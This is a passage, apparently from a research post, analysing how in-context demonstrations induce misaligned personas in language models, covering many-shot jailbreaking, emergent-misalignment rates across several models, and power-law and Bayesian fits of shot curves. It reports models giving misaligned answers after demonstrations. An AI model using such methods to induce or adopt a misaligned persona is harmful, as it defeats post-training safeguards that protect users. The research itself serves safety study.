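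Another of their results is hard to explain on the selection reading. On a different set of 35 questions, chosen to bring out character traits, examples written as a transcript within one message produced misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time. When the same kind of advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier turns in a real chat, the rate was 5% or less, unless the user also asked for more of the same. Marks and colleagues hold that whatever the Assistant does is evidence about its character, so its own turns should be the best evidence.

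A defender could reply that post-training makes the model keep to the Assistant character most reliably in the ordinary chat format, while a written-out transcript lets it write for some other speaker. That would fit Anil and colleagues' suggestion that unfamiliar speaker labels fall outside the conversations used in post-training. If so, the character in a transcript may not be the Assistant, so a transfer test needs to run in both formats.

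### How general the transfer is

Few of the other models that Liu and colleagues tested behaved like Gemini. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples and 12.5% after the false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% after the false beliefs but showed almost no effect after the financial examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 produced no misaligned answers, but this came from a quick screen with 32 answers per condition, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

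Open Qwen and Mistral models, some given as many as 128 demonstrations, showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, and most refused or became incoherent. This is a practical problem for anyone studying narrowing, because open models are the most likely to have base checkpoints available. All the open models tested were instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether their base versions would have transferred the behaviour.

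Broader demonstrations may work better. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave four open models eight malicious answers to eight varied questions. They report that this induced misalignment. On 2,000 prompts sampled from ordinary chat use, the models' answers scored an average of 17 out of 100 for how evil they were. This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding on diversity.

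Li and colleagues mainly studied how such demonstrations differ from fine-tuning. For models fine-tuned on insecure code, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. Answers to more distant prompts were less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. With the eight demonstrations, the average correlation was +0.43, so misbehaviour didn't fade with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning generalises from its data, while prompting changes the persona more broadly.

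The second half of that conclusion needs more support. In both cases, distance appears to be measured from the insecure code. The demonstrations contained none of that code, so there was no reason for their effect to fade with distance from it. The informative measurement would be distance from the demonstrations. The correlations also ranged from about zero in one model to +0.77 in another, so the average doesn't describe a consistent pattern.

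Evidence from models' internals is mixed, and most of it concerns fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds that four unrelated kinds of training data share a small set of "persona" directions that the model already has before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

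Li and colleagues found less agreement between datasets. In an Olmo model, the misalignment direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the one from bad medical advice, and removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Liu and colleagues tried something similar for examples in the prompt. They found a direction that tracked the effect in another open model, but steering along it did no better than steering along control directions. The internal evidence doesn't yet establish what demonstrations do, so behavioural transfer remains the more useful check.

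### A transfer test

A test of transfer needs traits on which a character and a rule would give different answers. Choosing traits that are all bad isn't enough. If demonstrations of psychopathy also raise the score for narcissism, the model could have taken on a single dark character, or it could still be following the rule about decent people.

Suppose the demonstrations show callousness, using one-word answers to balanced statements. A callous character of the familiar kind would probably also enjoy danger, but would not lie awake worrying about other people's approval. The ordinary Assistant would disclaim both traits, and neither is especially harmful. The experimenter can then score three sets of new statements after the same demonstrations, with these expected results:

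| What the model does | New callousness items | Thrill-seeking | Anxious need for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one word | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% |
| Copies answers to similar statements | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Rejects whatever the Assistant would say | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Plays the character | Rises | Rises | Stays low or falls |

The important comparison is between the last two columns. It works best if the trait answers start at about the same probability in both sets and the statements have similar lengths and wording. Suppose both start at 0.05, and after 64 demonstrations thrill-seeking reaches 0.50 and the need for approval 0.10. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, thrill-seeking rises by 2.94 and the need for approval by 0.75. The second figure estimates how much the demonstrations shifted the model's answers in general.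 The difference, 2.19, estimates the shift specific to the character.

The experimenter should then repeat the test with demonstrations of a different character, who is anxious for approval and avoids danger. If the two undemonstrated traits now move the other way, neither a general loosening nor unusually easy statements can explain both results. It helps to demonstrate this character through yet another trait, such as deference to authority, so that the model can't copy the scored answers.

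To avoid choosing traits by intuition alone, the experimenter can describe the character to the model in a sentence or two before running any demonstrations and check that the scores move as expected. In a similar condition, Liu and colleagues found that a description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, produced more misaligned answers than the demonstrations did in all three of their topics (69% against 41% for finance). If even a description of a callous character fails to raise thrill-seeking scores, the model may not associate the two traits, and a flat thrill-seeking curve after demonstrations would mean very little.

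Some of their other precautions are worth copying. They chose the unrelated questions from the wording alone, before looking at any results, and grouped near-duplicates so that one idea didn't count several times. They also ran the same material as documents, which shows how much of the change comes from reading about the trait. For longer written answers, refusals and incoherent replies need separate counts, because otherwise a checkpoint that refuses more often can seem to have lost the character.

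For a comparison between checkpoints, transfer needs to be read at the same level of the demonstrated trait. If the base checkpoint shows callousness in 90% of its answers and the instruction-tuned one in 40%, less thrill-seeking in the second may only mean that it has not gone as far. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers a way to correct for this. It measures how often fine-tuned models show a persona on the kind of prompt they were trained on ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on other kinds ($p_{\text{out}}$), and finds a straight line after a probit transformation:

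$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope and height of the fitted line are *a* and *b*. The result comes from fine-tuning and may not hold for demonstrations, and the falling rates in Gemini's longer prompts are a reason to doubt that it does. But the plot is easy to make from a shot curve, with one point for each number of demonstrations. If the instruction-tuned checkpoint's points lie on the base checkpoint's line, it takes up the same combination of traits but needs more demonstrations. If they lie below the line, it has learned the demonstrated answers without taking up as much of the character.

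## Fitting a power law and reading its parameters

A shot curve may contain more than a hundred measured NLLs, which makes it awkward to compare two checkpoints point by point. Anil and colleagues summarise each curve with three fitted numbers:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations and *K* is the floor. The other term, $C\,n^{-\alpha}$, is the part of the NLL that more demonstrations can remove, and *C* is its value after one demonstration. The exponent α sets how fast the term shrinks. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the term by $2^{-\alpha}$, which removes 29% of it if α is 0.5 but only 7% if α is 0.1.

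When *K* is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \mathrm{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

When *K* = 0, this is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot. A positive *K* makes the line flatten as it nears the floor.

People use the word "intercept" for several quantities. On the log-log plot, it is the height of the line at *n* = 1, which is *C* on the axis or log *C* in the equation. Anil and colleagues also describe it as the likelihood of the behaviour with no demonstrations, although the formula has no finite value at *n* = 0. In an appendix, they use the same word for *K*. A report that training "raised the intercept" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula. *C* is the most useful meaning for comparing checkpoints, with *K* reported separately as the floor.

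### From the curve to a number of demonstrations

The formula also gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a target NLL, *L*. With *K* = 0:

$$C\,n^{-\alpha} = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^{\alpha} = \frac{C}{L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A natural target is *L* = 0.693, the NLL of an answer with probability 0.5. Suppose two checkpoints have α = 0.5, with *C* = 4 for the first and *C* = 8 for the second. After one demonstration, the persona's answer has a probability of about 0.018 in the first and 0.0003 in the second. The first checkpoint needs (4/0.693)² ≈ 33 demonstrations to reach the target, and the second needs (8/0.693)² ≈ 133.

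Doubling *C* multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$. This factor is 4 when α is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.25 and 1,024 when it is 0.1, so a difference between two values of *C* is hard to interpret without the exponent. Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept requires an exponential increase in demonstrations. This is true if the intercept is log *C*, but if it is *C* itself, the number of demonstrations grows only as a power of *C*.

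They also describe the exponent as the speed of in-context learning, which is easy to misread. In the example, the second checkpoint needs four times as many demonstrations as the first for every target, as if each demonstration were worth a quarter as much to it. Yet both have the same exponent, because

$$4\left(\frac{n}{4}\right)^{-0.5} = 8\,n^{-0.5}$$

If post-training reduced the value of every demonstration by the same factor, the whole change would appear in *C*. An unchanged exponent therefore doesn't show that demonstrations have kept their effect.

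With a positive floor, the formula becomes $n = (C/(L-K))^{1/\alpha}$. If *C* is 4 and α is 0.5, a floor of 0.4 raises the required number of demonstrations from 33 to 186. If the floor is at or above the target, no number of demonstrations is enough.

Small errors in α greatly change the estimated number of demonstrations. For the checkpoint with *C* = 8, an exponent of 0.55 gives 85 demonstrations and one of 0.45 gives 229. In a real fit, errors in *C* and α partly offset each other within the range of the data, but not far beyond it. If the curve crosses the target within the measured range, reading the number directly from the curve is safer. An extrapolated number needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in all three parameters.

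### How general the law is

Researchers had found power laws in context length before anyone studied many-shot prompts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, in ordinary text, the loss on a token (its average NLL) falls roughly as a power of the token's position in the context. It suggests that the cause is either correlations in language itself or some general feature of the architecture and training. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that loss follows a power law in context length plus a constant, the same form as above with tokens in place of demonstrations. In its 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplied the removable part of the loss by about 0.7, which implies an exponent of about 0.5.

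Anil and colleagues found power laws for harmful behaviour. They also tested six benign benchmarks, and the law held even for logic, ambiguous pronouns and popular misconceptions, which suggests that it doesn't depend on harmful content. The four categories of harmful request had similar exponents despite their very different content. Anil and colleagues conclude that similar mechanisms probably underlie many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning.

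Bigelow and colleagues assume the power law in their Bayesian model, so evidence for a persona grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$ instead of in proportion to *n*. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 48 demonstrations. Since benign tasks follow the same law, a persona's exponent is informative only when compared with the exponent of a control task run on the same checkpoint.

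More demonstrations don't always produce better answers, though. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by only about 1.8%, and that its accuracy declined after 64 demonstrations. GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. According to *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024), earlier work found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with fewer than the maximum number of demonstrations on over half of the benchmarks.

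These results are for accuracy, which can stay flat while the NLL of the right answer keeps falling, so they don't refute the power law. They are still a reason for caution about extrapolation. With positive *C* and α, the fitted NLL can only fall as examples are added, so the curve can't predict a decline in performance beyond the last measured point.

### Model size

Anil and colleagues also fitted power laws to insulting replies from five sizes of model in the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had gone through reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents and generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of insulting the user. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* likewise found larger exponents in larger models on ordinary text.

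The pattern isn't universal. On TruthfulQA, the misconceptions benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Anil and colleagues tested an older model family with up to 52 billion parameters. There they could fit every size with the same exponent, using a formula in which the number of parameters *N* changes only the floor:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1+\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

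The first term describes the effect of demonstrations and the second describes the effect of size. This formula failed on the psychopathy questionnaire, which is the closest of these three tasks to persona induction.

Size can therefore change the exponent, the floor or both, depending on the task, so only checkpoints of equal size can be compared without this confound. For example, an 8-billion-parameter base model can be compared with its instruction-tuned version. If the same base model were compared with a 70-billion-parameter assistant and the assistant had the higher exponent, size alone could explain the difference.

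### A toy model of attention

Why should the NLL follow a power law at all? Anil and colleagues derive one from a simplified transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The simplified model works in three steps:

1. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration onto its last token.
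2. In a middle layer, one attention head gives equal weight to all these last tokens and averages what they contain.
3. Later layers combine this average with the new question to produce an answer.

The demonstrations affect the answer only through the head's average. Let $v_i$ be the vector from the *i*th demonstration, drawn at random from a distribution with mean *v* and covariance Σ. The head's output is then

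$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Let *f*(*h*) be the probability of the demonstrated behaviour when the head's output is *h*. For large *n*, $h_n$ is close to *v*, so a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(h_n) \approx f(v) + \nabla f(v)\cdot(h_n - v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_n - v)^{\top} H\,(h_n - v)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *f* at *v*. The next step is to average over random choices of demonstrations. The middle term vanishes, because $h_n$ equals *v* on average. The last term depends on the variance of $h_n$, and the variance of a mean of *n* independent draws is 1/*n* times that of a single draw. Therefore

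$$\mathbb{E}\,f(h_n) \approx f(v) + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{2n}$$

The probability approaches its limit as 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of −1, or α = 1 in the notation used above. (The published version omits the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the exponent.) The NLL approaches its limit at the same rate, provided the limiting probability isn't zero. A few demonstrations give the head a noisy estimate of the behaviour, and the effect of that noise on the probability falls as 1/*n*. The derivation doesn't guarantee improvement, because if Tr(*H*Σ) were positive, adding demonstrations would make the behaviour less likely.

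Anil and colleagues point out another source of the same exponent, the token that marks the start of the text. A head's attention weights sum to one, and some of that weight goes to the start token. If this token gets ε times the weight of one demonstration, its share is ε/(*n* + ε), which also falls as 1/*n* when *n* is large.

The toy model shows that averaging over demonstrations can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether real models work this way. The assumptions of equal attention, independent demonstrations and a single head are all strong. The toy model also contains no suppressed persona, so it doesn't specifically explain how a model adopts one.

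Arora and colleagues reject it outright because, they argue, the curves that fit real models best level off at both ends, whereas the toy model's curve levels off only at large *n*. That seems too hasty, because the derivation assumes a large *n* and so makes no prediction for the first few demonstrations, and because the start token's share is finite at *n* = 0.

The toy model's fixed exponent, α = 1, is a bigger problem. On Anil and colleagues' plots of harmful answers, even a fall through the whole range, from about 560 to 400, between 1 and 64 demonstrations would give an apparent exponent of only 0.08. A questionnaire curve that falls a hundredfold between 2 and 128 demonstrations, well within the range they plot, has an exponent of 1.1. The toy model gives the same exponent in both cases, so something else would have to explain the difference, and a high floor could do so for the long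 answers.

### The bounded form

Since the plain power law is infinite at *n* = 0, Anil and colleagues also propose a bounded version:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

This curve starts at *C* + *K* with no demonstrations, stays fairly flat until *n* is comparable to $n_c$, then bends into an ordinary power law. *C* now means the removable part with no demonstrations, so it can't be compared directly with the *C* of a plain fit. When *n* is large, the plain law's *C* corresponds to $C\,n_c^{\alpha}$ in the bounded form. With *K* = 0, the number of demonstrations needed for a target becomes

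$$n = n_c\left[\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha} - 1\right]$$

If *C* is 4, α is 0.5 and $n_c$ is 8, reaching a probability of 0.5 takes 258 demonstrations.

The flat start can make checkpoints with the same exponent look different. Suppose a base checkpoint has $n_c$ = 8 and its instruction-tuned version has $n_c$ = 32, both with α = 0.5 and no floor. On a log-log plot, a straight line from 1 to 128 demonstrations would have a slope of −0.28 for the base checkpoint and −0.16 for the instruction-tuned one. A researcher using the plain law might conclude that post-training had nearly halved the exponent, when it had only made the fall start later.

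The evidence for the bounded form comes mainly from four sizes of an older model family on the psychopathy questionnaire, where it described the curves well even at small *n*. Anil and colleagues concede that it might fit better simply because it has an extra parameter, although they think the results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K count against that. Arora and colleagues note that nobody gave a theoretical reason for it. They also show that moving one term produces a logistic curve in log *n*:

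$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = \frac{C}{1 + (n/n_c)^{\alpha}} + K$$

The two shapes are almost identical, and in their tests the plain, bounded, logistic and Bayesian curves all fitted about equally well. A good fit is therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism. The same shape appears in research on human memory, where *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* fits the bounded form with *K* = 0 to data on how much people retain over time.

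When the formula includes a floor, ordinary linear regression on a log-log plot doesn't work, so fitting it requires a numerical optimiser. Arora and colleagues first used Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, and got noisy results and obviously poor fits. They switched to L-BFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the error, and kept the parameters with the lowest error from the whole run. They also did most of the calculation with logarithms to avoid extremely large or small numbers, for example storing log *C* instead of *C*, which also keeps *C* positive. It is sensible to start the optimiser from several values of *K* and check whether it reaches the same answer.

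### When the floor hides the exponent

Suppose the NLL of a long answer falls from 120 to 100 between 1 and 32 demonstrations. If the floor is zero, the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(120/100)}{\ln 32} \approx 0.05$$

This looks like very slow learning. But part of a long answer's NLL comes from its exact wording and would remain even if the model had fully adopted the persona. If that part is 90, only 30 was removable at the start and 10 remains after 32 demonstrations. The exponent is then

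$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(30/10)}{\ln 32} \approx 0.32$$

The same two measurements give exponents that differ by a factor of six, depending only on the floor.

The points in between don't help much in choosing the floor. At about six demonstrations, the curve with no floor is at 109.5 and the curve with a floor of 90 is at 107.3, a gap of 2%. At 1,024 demonstrations the curves would be at 83 and 93, but few experiments go that far. Over a short range, a higher floor with a larger exponent fits almost as well as a lower floor with a smaller exponent.

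Ackerman and Panickssery's results show that a fit without a floor can be misleading. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the average NLL per token. For insulting replies, the line for the original Llama checkpoint was nearly flat, with a slope of −0.013 and a confidence interval of ±0.001. Yet across their tests, this checkpoint was highly susceptible at 48 demonstrations, while prompts with four demonstrations or none mostly failed. A tiny slope can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because it scales the floor too. The narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the fit is sound, because its calculation assumes that a straight line is the right shape.

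A floor can also make model size appear to affect the exponent when it doesn't. If a small and a large model both have *C* = 10 and α = 0.5, but floors of 10 and 5, then between 1 and 64 demonstrations the small model's NLL falls from 20 to 11.25 and the large model's falls from 15 to 6.25. Fits without a floor would give exponents of 0.14 and 0.21, so the large model would appear to learn faster from demonstrations. This might explain part of the size effect that Anil and colleagues found, since they measured it on full-length insulting replies.

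The same error could affect a comparison between base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. Post-training makes a model's own style more uniform, so it may raise the floor for answers written in someone else's style. The exponent would then seem to fall even if the persona were just as easy to induce.

The simplest remedy is to use one-word answers, whose floor should be close to zero once the model has learned the format. For longer answers, the experimenter can fit α at several fixed values of the floor *K* and report the range of exponents that fit the data acceptably. If that range is wide, the data don't support a claim about the exponent. Two checkpoints may have different floors, so a difference between their exponents is convincing only if it holds for every plausible pair of floors.

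### When averaging creates the power law

Even if the floor is zero and the measurements are perfect, the exponent may describe the set of questions instead of the way the model learns. This possibility follows from the mathematics of averages, not from experiments on personas.

Imagine that the NLL on each question falls exponentially, as $C e^{-rn}$, with a rate *r* that differs between questions. Let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape α and scale 1/$n_c$. The average over questions is then

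$$\int_0^\infty C e^{-rn}\,\frac{n_c^{\alpha}\,r^{\alpha-1}e^{-n_c r}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,dr = C\left(\frac{n_c}{n_c+n}\right)^{\alpha} = C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ(α) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is exactly the bounded power law, although no individual question follows a power law. A floor shared by all the questions would simply add *K*. The average falls more slowly than an exponential because the quick questions soon contribute almost nothing, leaving the slow ones to dominate.

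In this calculation, the exponent $\alpha$ is the shape parameter of the distribution of rates. The standard deviation of the rates is $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times their mean, so a smaller exponent means the rates vary more relative to their mean. The table shows the percentage of the initial NLL that remains for three sets of questions, each with a mean rate of 0.1 per demonstration.

| Demonstrations | All questions at the same rate | Moderate spread (α = 2) | Wide spread (α = 0.5) |
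|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 37.8 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 2.8 | 21.8 |

Post-training could therefore lower the exponent by making a few statements very resistant and leaving the rest unchanged. If it instead halved the rate for every question, $n_c$ would double and the exponent would stay the same.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding argument for repeated sampling, in which a model attempts each problem many times and needs to succeed only once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* independent attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with *k*. Yet earlier studies had found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law in *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the individual curves for 128 maths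 problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts and found that they fell exponentially.

They also prove, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* for large *k* only if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The gamma density has the same form near zero, $r^{\alpha-1}$. In both cases, the hardest items alone determine the exponent far along the curve. Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so the model had no cluster of very hard prompts, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

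The analogy with demonstrations is incomplete. Repeated attempts are independent by design, so exponential decline follows from basic probability. A model can combine the demonstrations in a prompt, so exponential decline on each question is only an assumption. It has some basis, since a simple Bayesian learner would show roughly this pattern once the persona had become likely.

Psychologists faced the same problem in human learning, where performance averaged over people seemed to improve as a power of practice. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, proved that averaging exponential curves can produce a power function when people learn at different rates. Murre (2023) extended the analysis in *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape*, using several distributions of rates, including the gamma. The 2011 proof covers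 differences in rate but not in starting level or floor. It also leaves out sampling noise, which Murre and Chessa say tends to make spurious power-law fits more common.

There is good evidence that averaging biases people's learning curves towards a power function. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 24 skill-learning experiments with 475 participants, in which an exponential curve fitted better than a power function in more than 80% of individual cases before averaging introduced this bias. But individual curves need not be exponential either. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single one. At the joins, performance dropped briefly, then usually rose above its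 earlier level. A shot curve averaged over questions could hide similar jumps if the model switched to the persona at a different number of examples on each question.

Anyone with the item scores can check this without running the model again. In the sliding-window design, with 500 windows of 128 pairs, 373 of the questions appear once after every number of demonstrations from 0 to 127. If a question's NLL declines exponentially, plotting its logarithm against *n* on a linear axis gives a straight line. Single-question curves are noisy, so it may help to use several shuffles and group questions whose NLL starts at a similar level and falls at a similar rate. Half of the shuffles can be used to choose the groups and the other half to plot them. If the grouped curves are nearly exponential while the overall average follows a power law, the exponent mainly reflects differences among the questions.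 If each group follows a power law with about the same exponent, averaging is a less likely explanation for the power law. A change in that exponent between checkpoints is then more likely to reflect a change in how the model learns from demonstrations.

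## Fitting a Bayesian curve that separates prior from evidence

A power-law fit can show that one checkpoint needs four times as many demonstrations as another, but not why. The persona may start out less likely, or each demonstration may provide weaker evidence for it, and both changes can affect the same fitted parameter. A Bayesian curve has a separate parameter for each. The prior is the persona's probability before any demonstrations, and the evidence rate is how much each demonstration shifts the log-odds towards the persona.

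The idea goes back to Xie and colleagues (2021), who described in-context learning as inference over concepts learned in pretraining, a general form of the selection reading. Wolf and colleagues (2023) also used hidden variables of this kind. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, criticise these theories for lacking direct tests on realistic models.

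Any such theory limits what suppressing a persona can achieve. Suppose the persona has a starting weight ρ above zero, and each demonstration multiplies its odds by at least *r*, where *r* is greater than 1. After *n* demonstrations the odds are at least $\rho r^n$, so they reach 1 after at most $\ln(1/\rho)/\ln r$ demonstrations. This number is finite however small ρ is, and making the persona a thousand times less likely adds only $\ln(1000)/\ln r$ to it. In practice, the context window may be too short to hold that many demonstrations.

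### From Bayes' theorem to a curve

Arora and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for the shot curve. The simplest version has two hypotheses about who is speaking, the persona and the default character, with starting weights $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ that add up to one. The persona gives the demonstrated answer with probability $P^+$, and the default character with a lower probability, $P^-$. By Bayes' theorem, each demonstration multiplies the persona's odds by $P^+/P^-$, so *n* demonstrations multiply them by $(P^+/P^-)^n$.

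That would be right for an ideal learner and identical demonstrations. A language model reads a prompt token by token, and some demonstrations are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by a fitted number that they call the efficiency. They write it as *K*, but since *K* is also the usual symbol for the floor of a power law, κ is less confusing. If $w_n$ is the persona's weight after *n* demonstrations, then

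$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

With κ = 0.2, it takes five demonstrations to move the odds as far as one would for the ideal learner. The probability of the demonstrated answer is an average over the two characters:

$$p(n) = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)P^-$$

When the prior is small, the curve starts near $P^-$, stays almost flat for a while, then rises and levels off at $P^+$. Taking logarithms of the odds gives a straight line:

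$$\ln\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + n\,\kappa\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

The prior sets the height of this line at zero demonstrations. Its slope, $\kappa\ln(P^+/P^-)$, is the evidence rate.

Suppose $P^+$ is 0.9 and $P^-$ is 0.3, a ratio of 3, and κ is 0.2. The evidence rate is then 0.2 × ln 3 ≈ 0.22 per demonstration. A persona with a prior of 0.001 starts with log-odds of −6.9, so it reaches even odds after 6.9/0.22 ≈ 31 demonstrations. The table shows how its probability rises with the number of demonstrations.

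| Demonstrations | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the persona | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The weight rises ninefold over the first ten demonstrations, but the answer probability hardly changes. When the two characters are equally likely, the answer probability need not be 0.5, and here it is 0.6.

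If the prior is 0.000001 instead, even odds come at about 63 demonstrations. On a linear axis, the whole curve moves about 31 demonstrations to the right and rises over the same number of demonstrations as before. Halving the evidence rate doubles the number of demonstrations needed to reach every level, which stretches the curve and makes the rise slower. Most published plots have a logarithmic axis, on which this stretch becomes a shift, so someone judging the curves by eye could easily confuse a lower evidence rate with a lower prior.

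### What the data can pin down

A curve may not contain enough information to estimate every parameter in the formula. Suppose the persona's answer has a probability of 0.05 before any demonstration. The default character may give that answer 5% of the time ($P^- = 0.05$) while the persona's prior weight is almost zero, or the default character may never give it while the persona's prior weight is about 0.05. A long flat start favours the first explanation. If the curve rises immediately, $P^-$ and the prior are hard to separate.

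κ is also a poor number to compare between checkpoints. If post-training lowers $P^-$ from 0.3 to 0.03, each demonstration is more surprising coming from the default character, and the ratio rises from 3 to 30. With κ fixed at 0.2, the evidence rate would go from 0.22 to 0.68. A fitted κ could therefore fall by two-thirds while the demonstrations kept their effect on the odds. The product $\kappa\ln(P^+/P^-)$ is safer to report.

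The reversed questionnaires help here because Arora and colleagues fit each trait and its opposite with a shared set of priors, so both curves contribute to the estimate of the trait's initial weight.

Their general version covers *M* characters or tasks and needs *M*² + *M* + 1 parameters including the efficiency, or 31 for five tasks. Most of these parameters describe how likely one character would be to give another's answers, which nobody observes directly, so Arora and colleagues force many of them to be equal. This leaves 3*M* + 1 parameters, or 16 for five tasks. On small models trained on artificial data, the full version fitted complete curves slightly better, with a typical error of 2.7% of the average probability, compared with 2.8% for the simpler version. When both versions had only the first 5% of each curve to fit and had to predict the rest, the full version's error was 18.2%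 and the simpler version's was 4.9%.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow and colleagues begin with the log-odds of the persona against everything else. In their questionnaires, every demonstrated answer agrees with the persona and disagrees with the alternative, so under simple Bayesian reasoning the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations, *n*. They instead assume that later demonstrations add less, because earlier work had found power laws in context length.

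If the *i*th demonstration adds $A\,i^{-\alpha}$ to the log-odds, with α between 0 and 1, the total after *n* is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A\,i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,n^{1-\alpha} = \gamma n^{1-\alpha}$$

The whole curve is then

$$\ln\frac{p(n)}{1-p(n)} = b + \gamma n^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, which is negative for a suppressed persona, and γ is positive. The published equations reverse a sign at one point, so anyone copying them should check that the probability rises with *n*. With α = 0.5, the first 16 demonstrations add 4γ to the log-odds, and adding another 4γ takes 48 more.

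Redundancy is one plausible reason for the diminishing returns. Ten statements about enjoying manipulation say less about a character than ten statements about manipulation, empathy, risk and honesty. Zhang and colleagues write this idea into the log-odds as a penalty for each pair of similar demonstrations:

$$L = b + \sum_{i} e_i - \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

where *L* is the log-odds, $e_i$ is the evidence from the *i*th demonstration alone, and $r_{ij}$ is larger when demonstrations *i* and *j* overlap more. They don't estimate the penalties in their main experiments, which use at most 12 demonstrations.

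In longer prompts, a constant penalty per pair would eventually outweigh the evidence, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of *n*. If every demonstration adds 0.22 and every pair subtracts 0.002, the total peaks at about 110 demonstrations and returns to zero at 221. The formula could produce the smooth $n^{1-\alpha}$ that Bigelow and colleagues assume only if the overlap shrank in longer prompts or the penalty leveled off.

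A direct test would keep the number of demonstrations fixed and vary only how similar they are. If redundancy causes the diminishing returns, a varied set of statements about the same trait should give a larger γ, a smaller α, or both.

Bigelow and colleagues also treat the probability of the persona's answer as the persona's weight. This is equivalent to setting $P^+$ to 1 and $P^-$ to 0 in the other formula, and it can greatly change the estimated prior. In the worked example, the answer started with a probability of 0.30 (log-odds of −0.84), although the persona had a weight of only 0.001 (log-odds of −6.9). Priors estimated with the two formulas therefore can't be compared, even for the same data.

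### The crossover point

In this model, the crossover point is where the log-odds reach zero. Setting $b + \gamma n^{1-\alpha} = 0$ and solving for *n* gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

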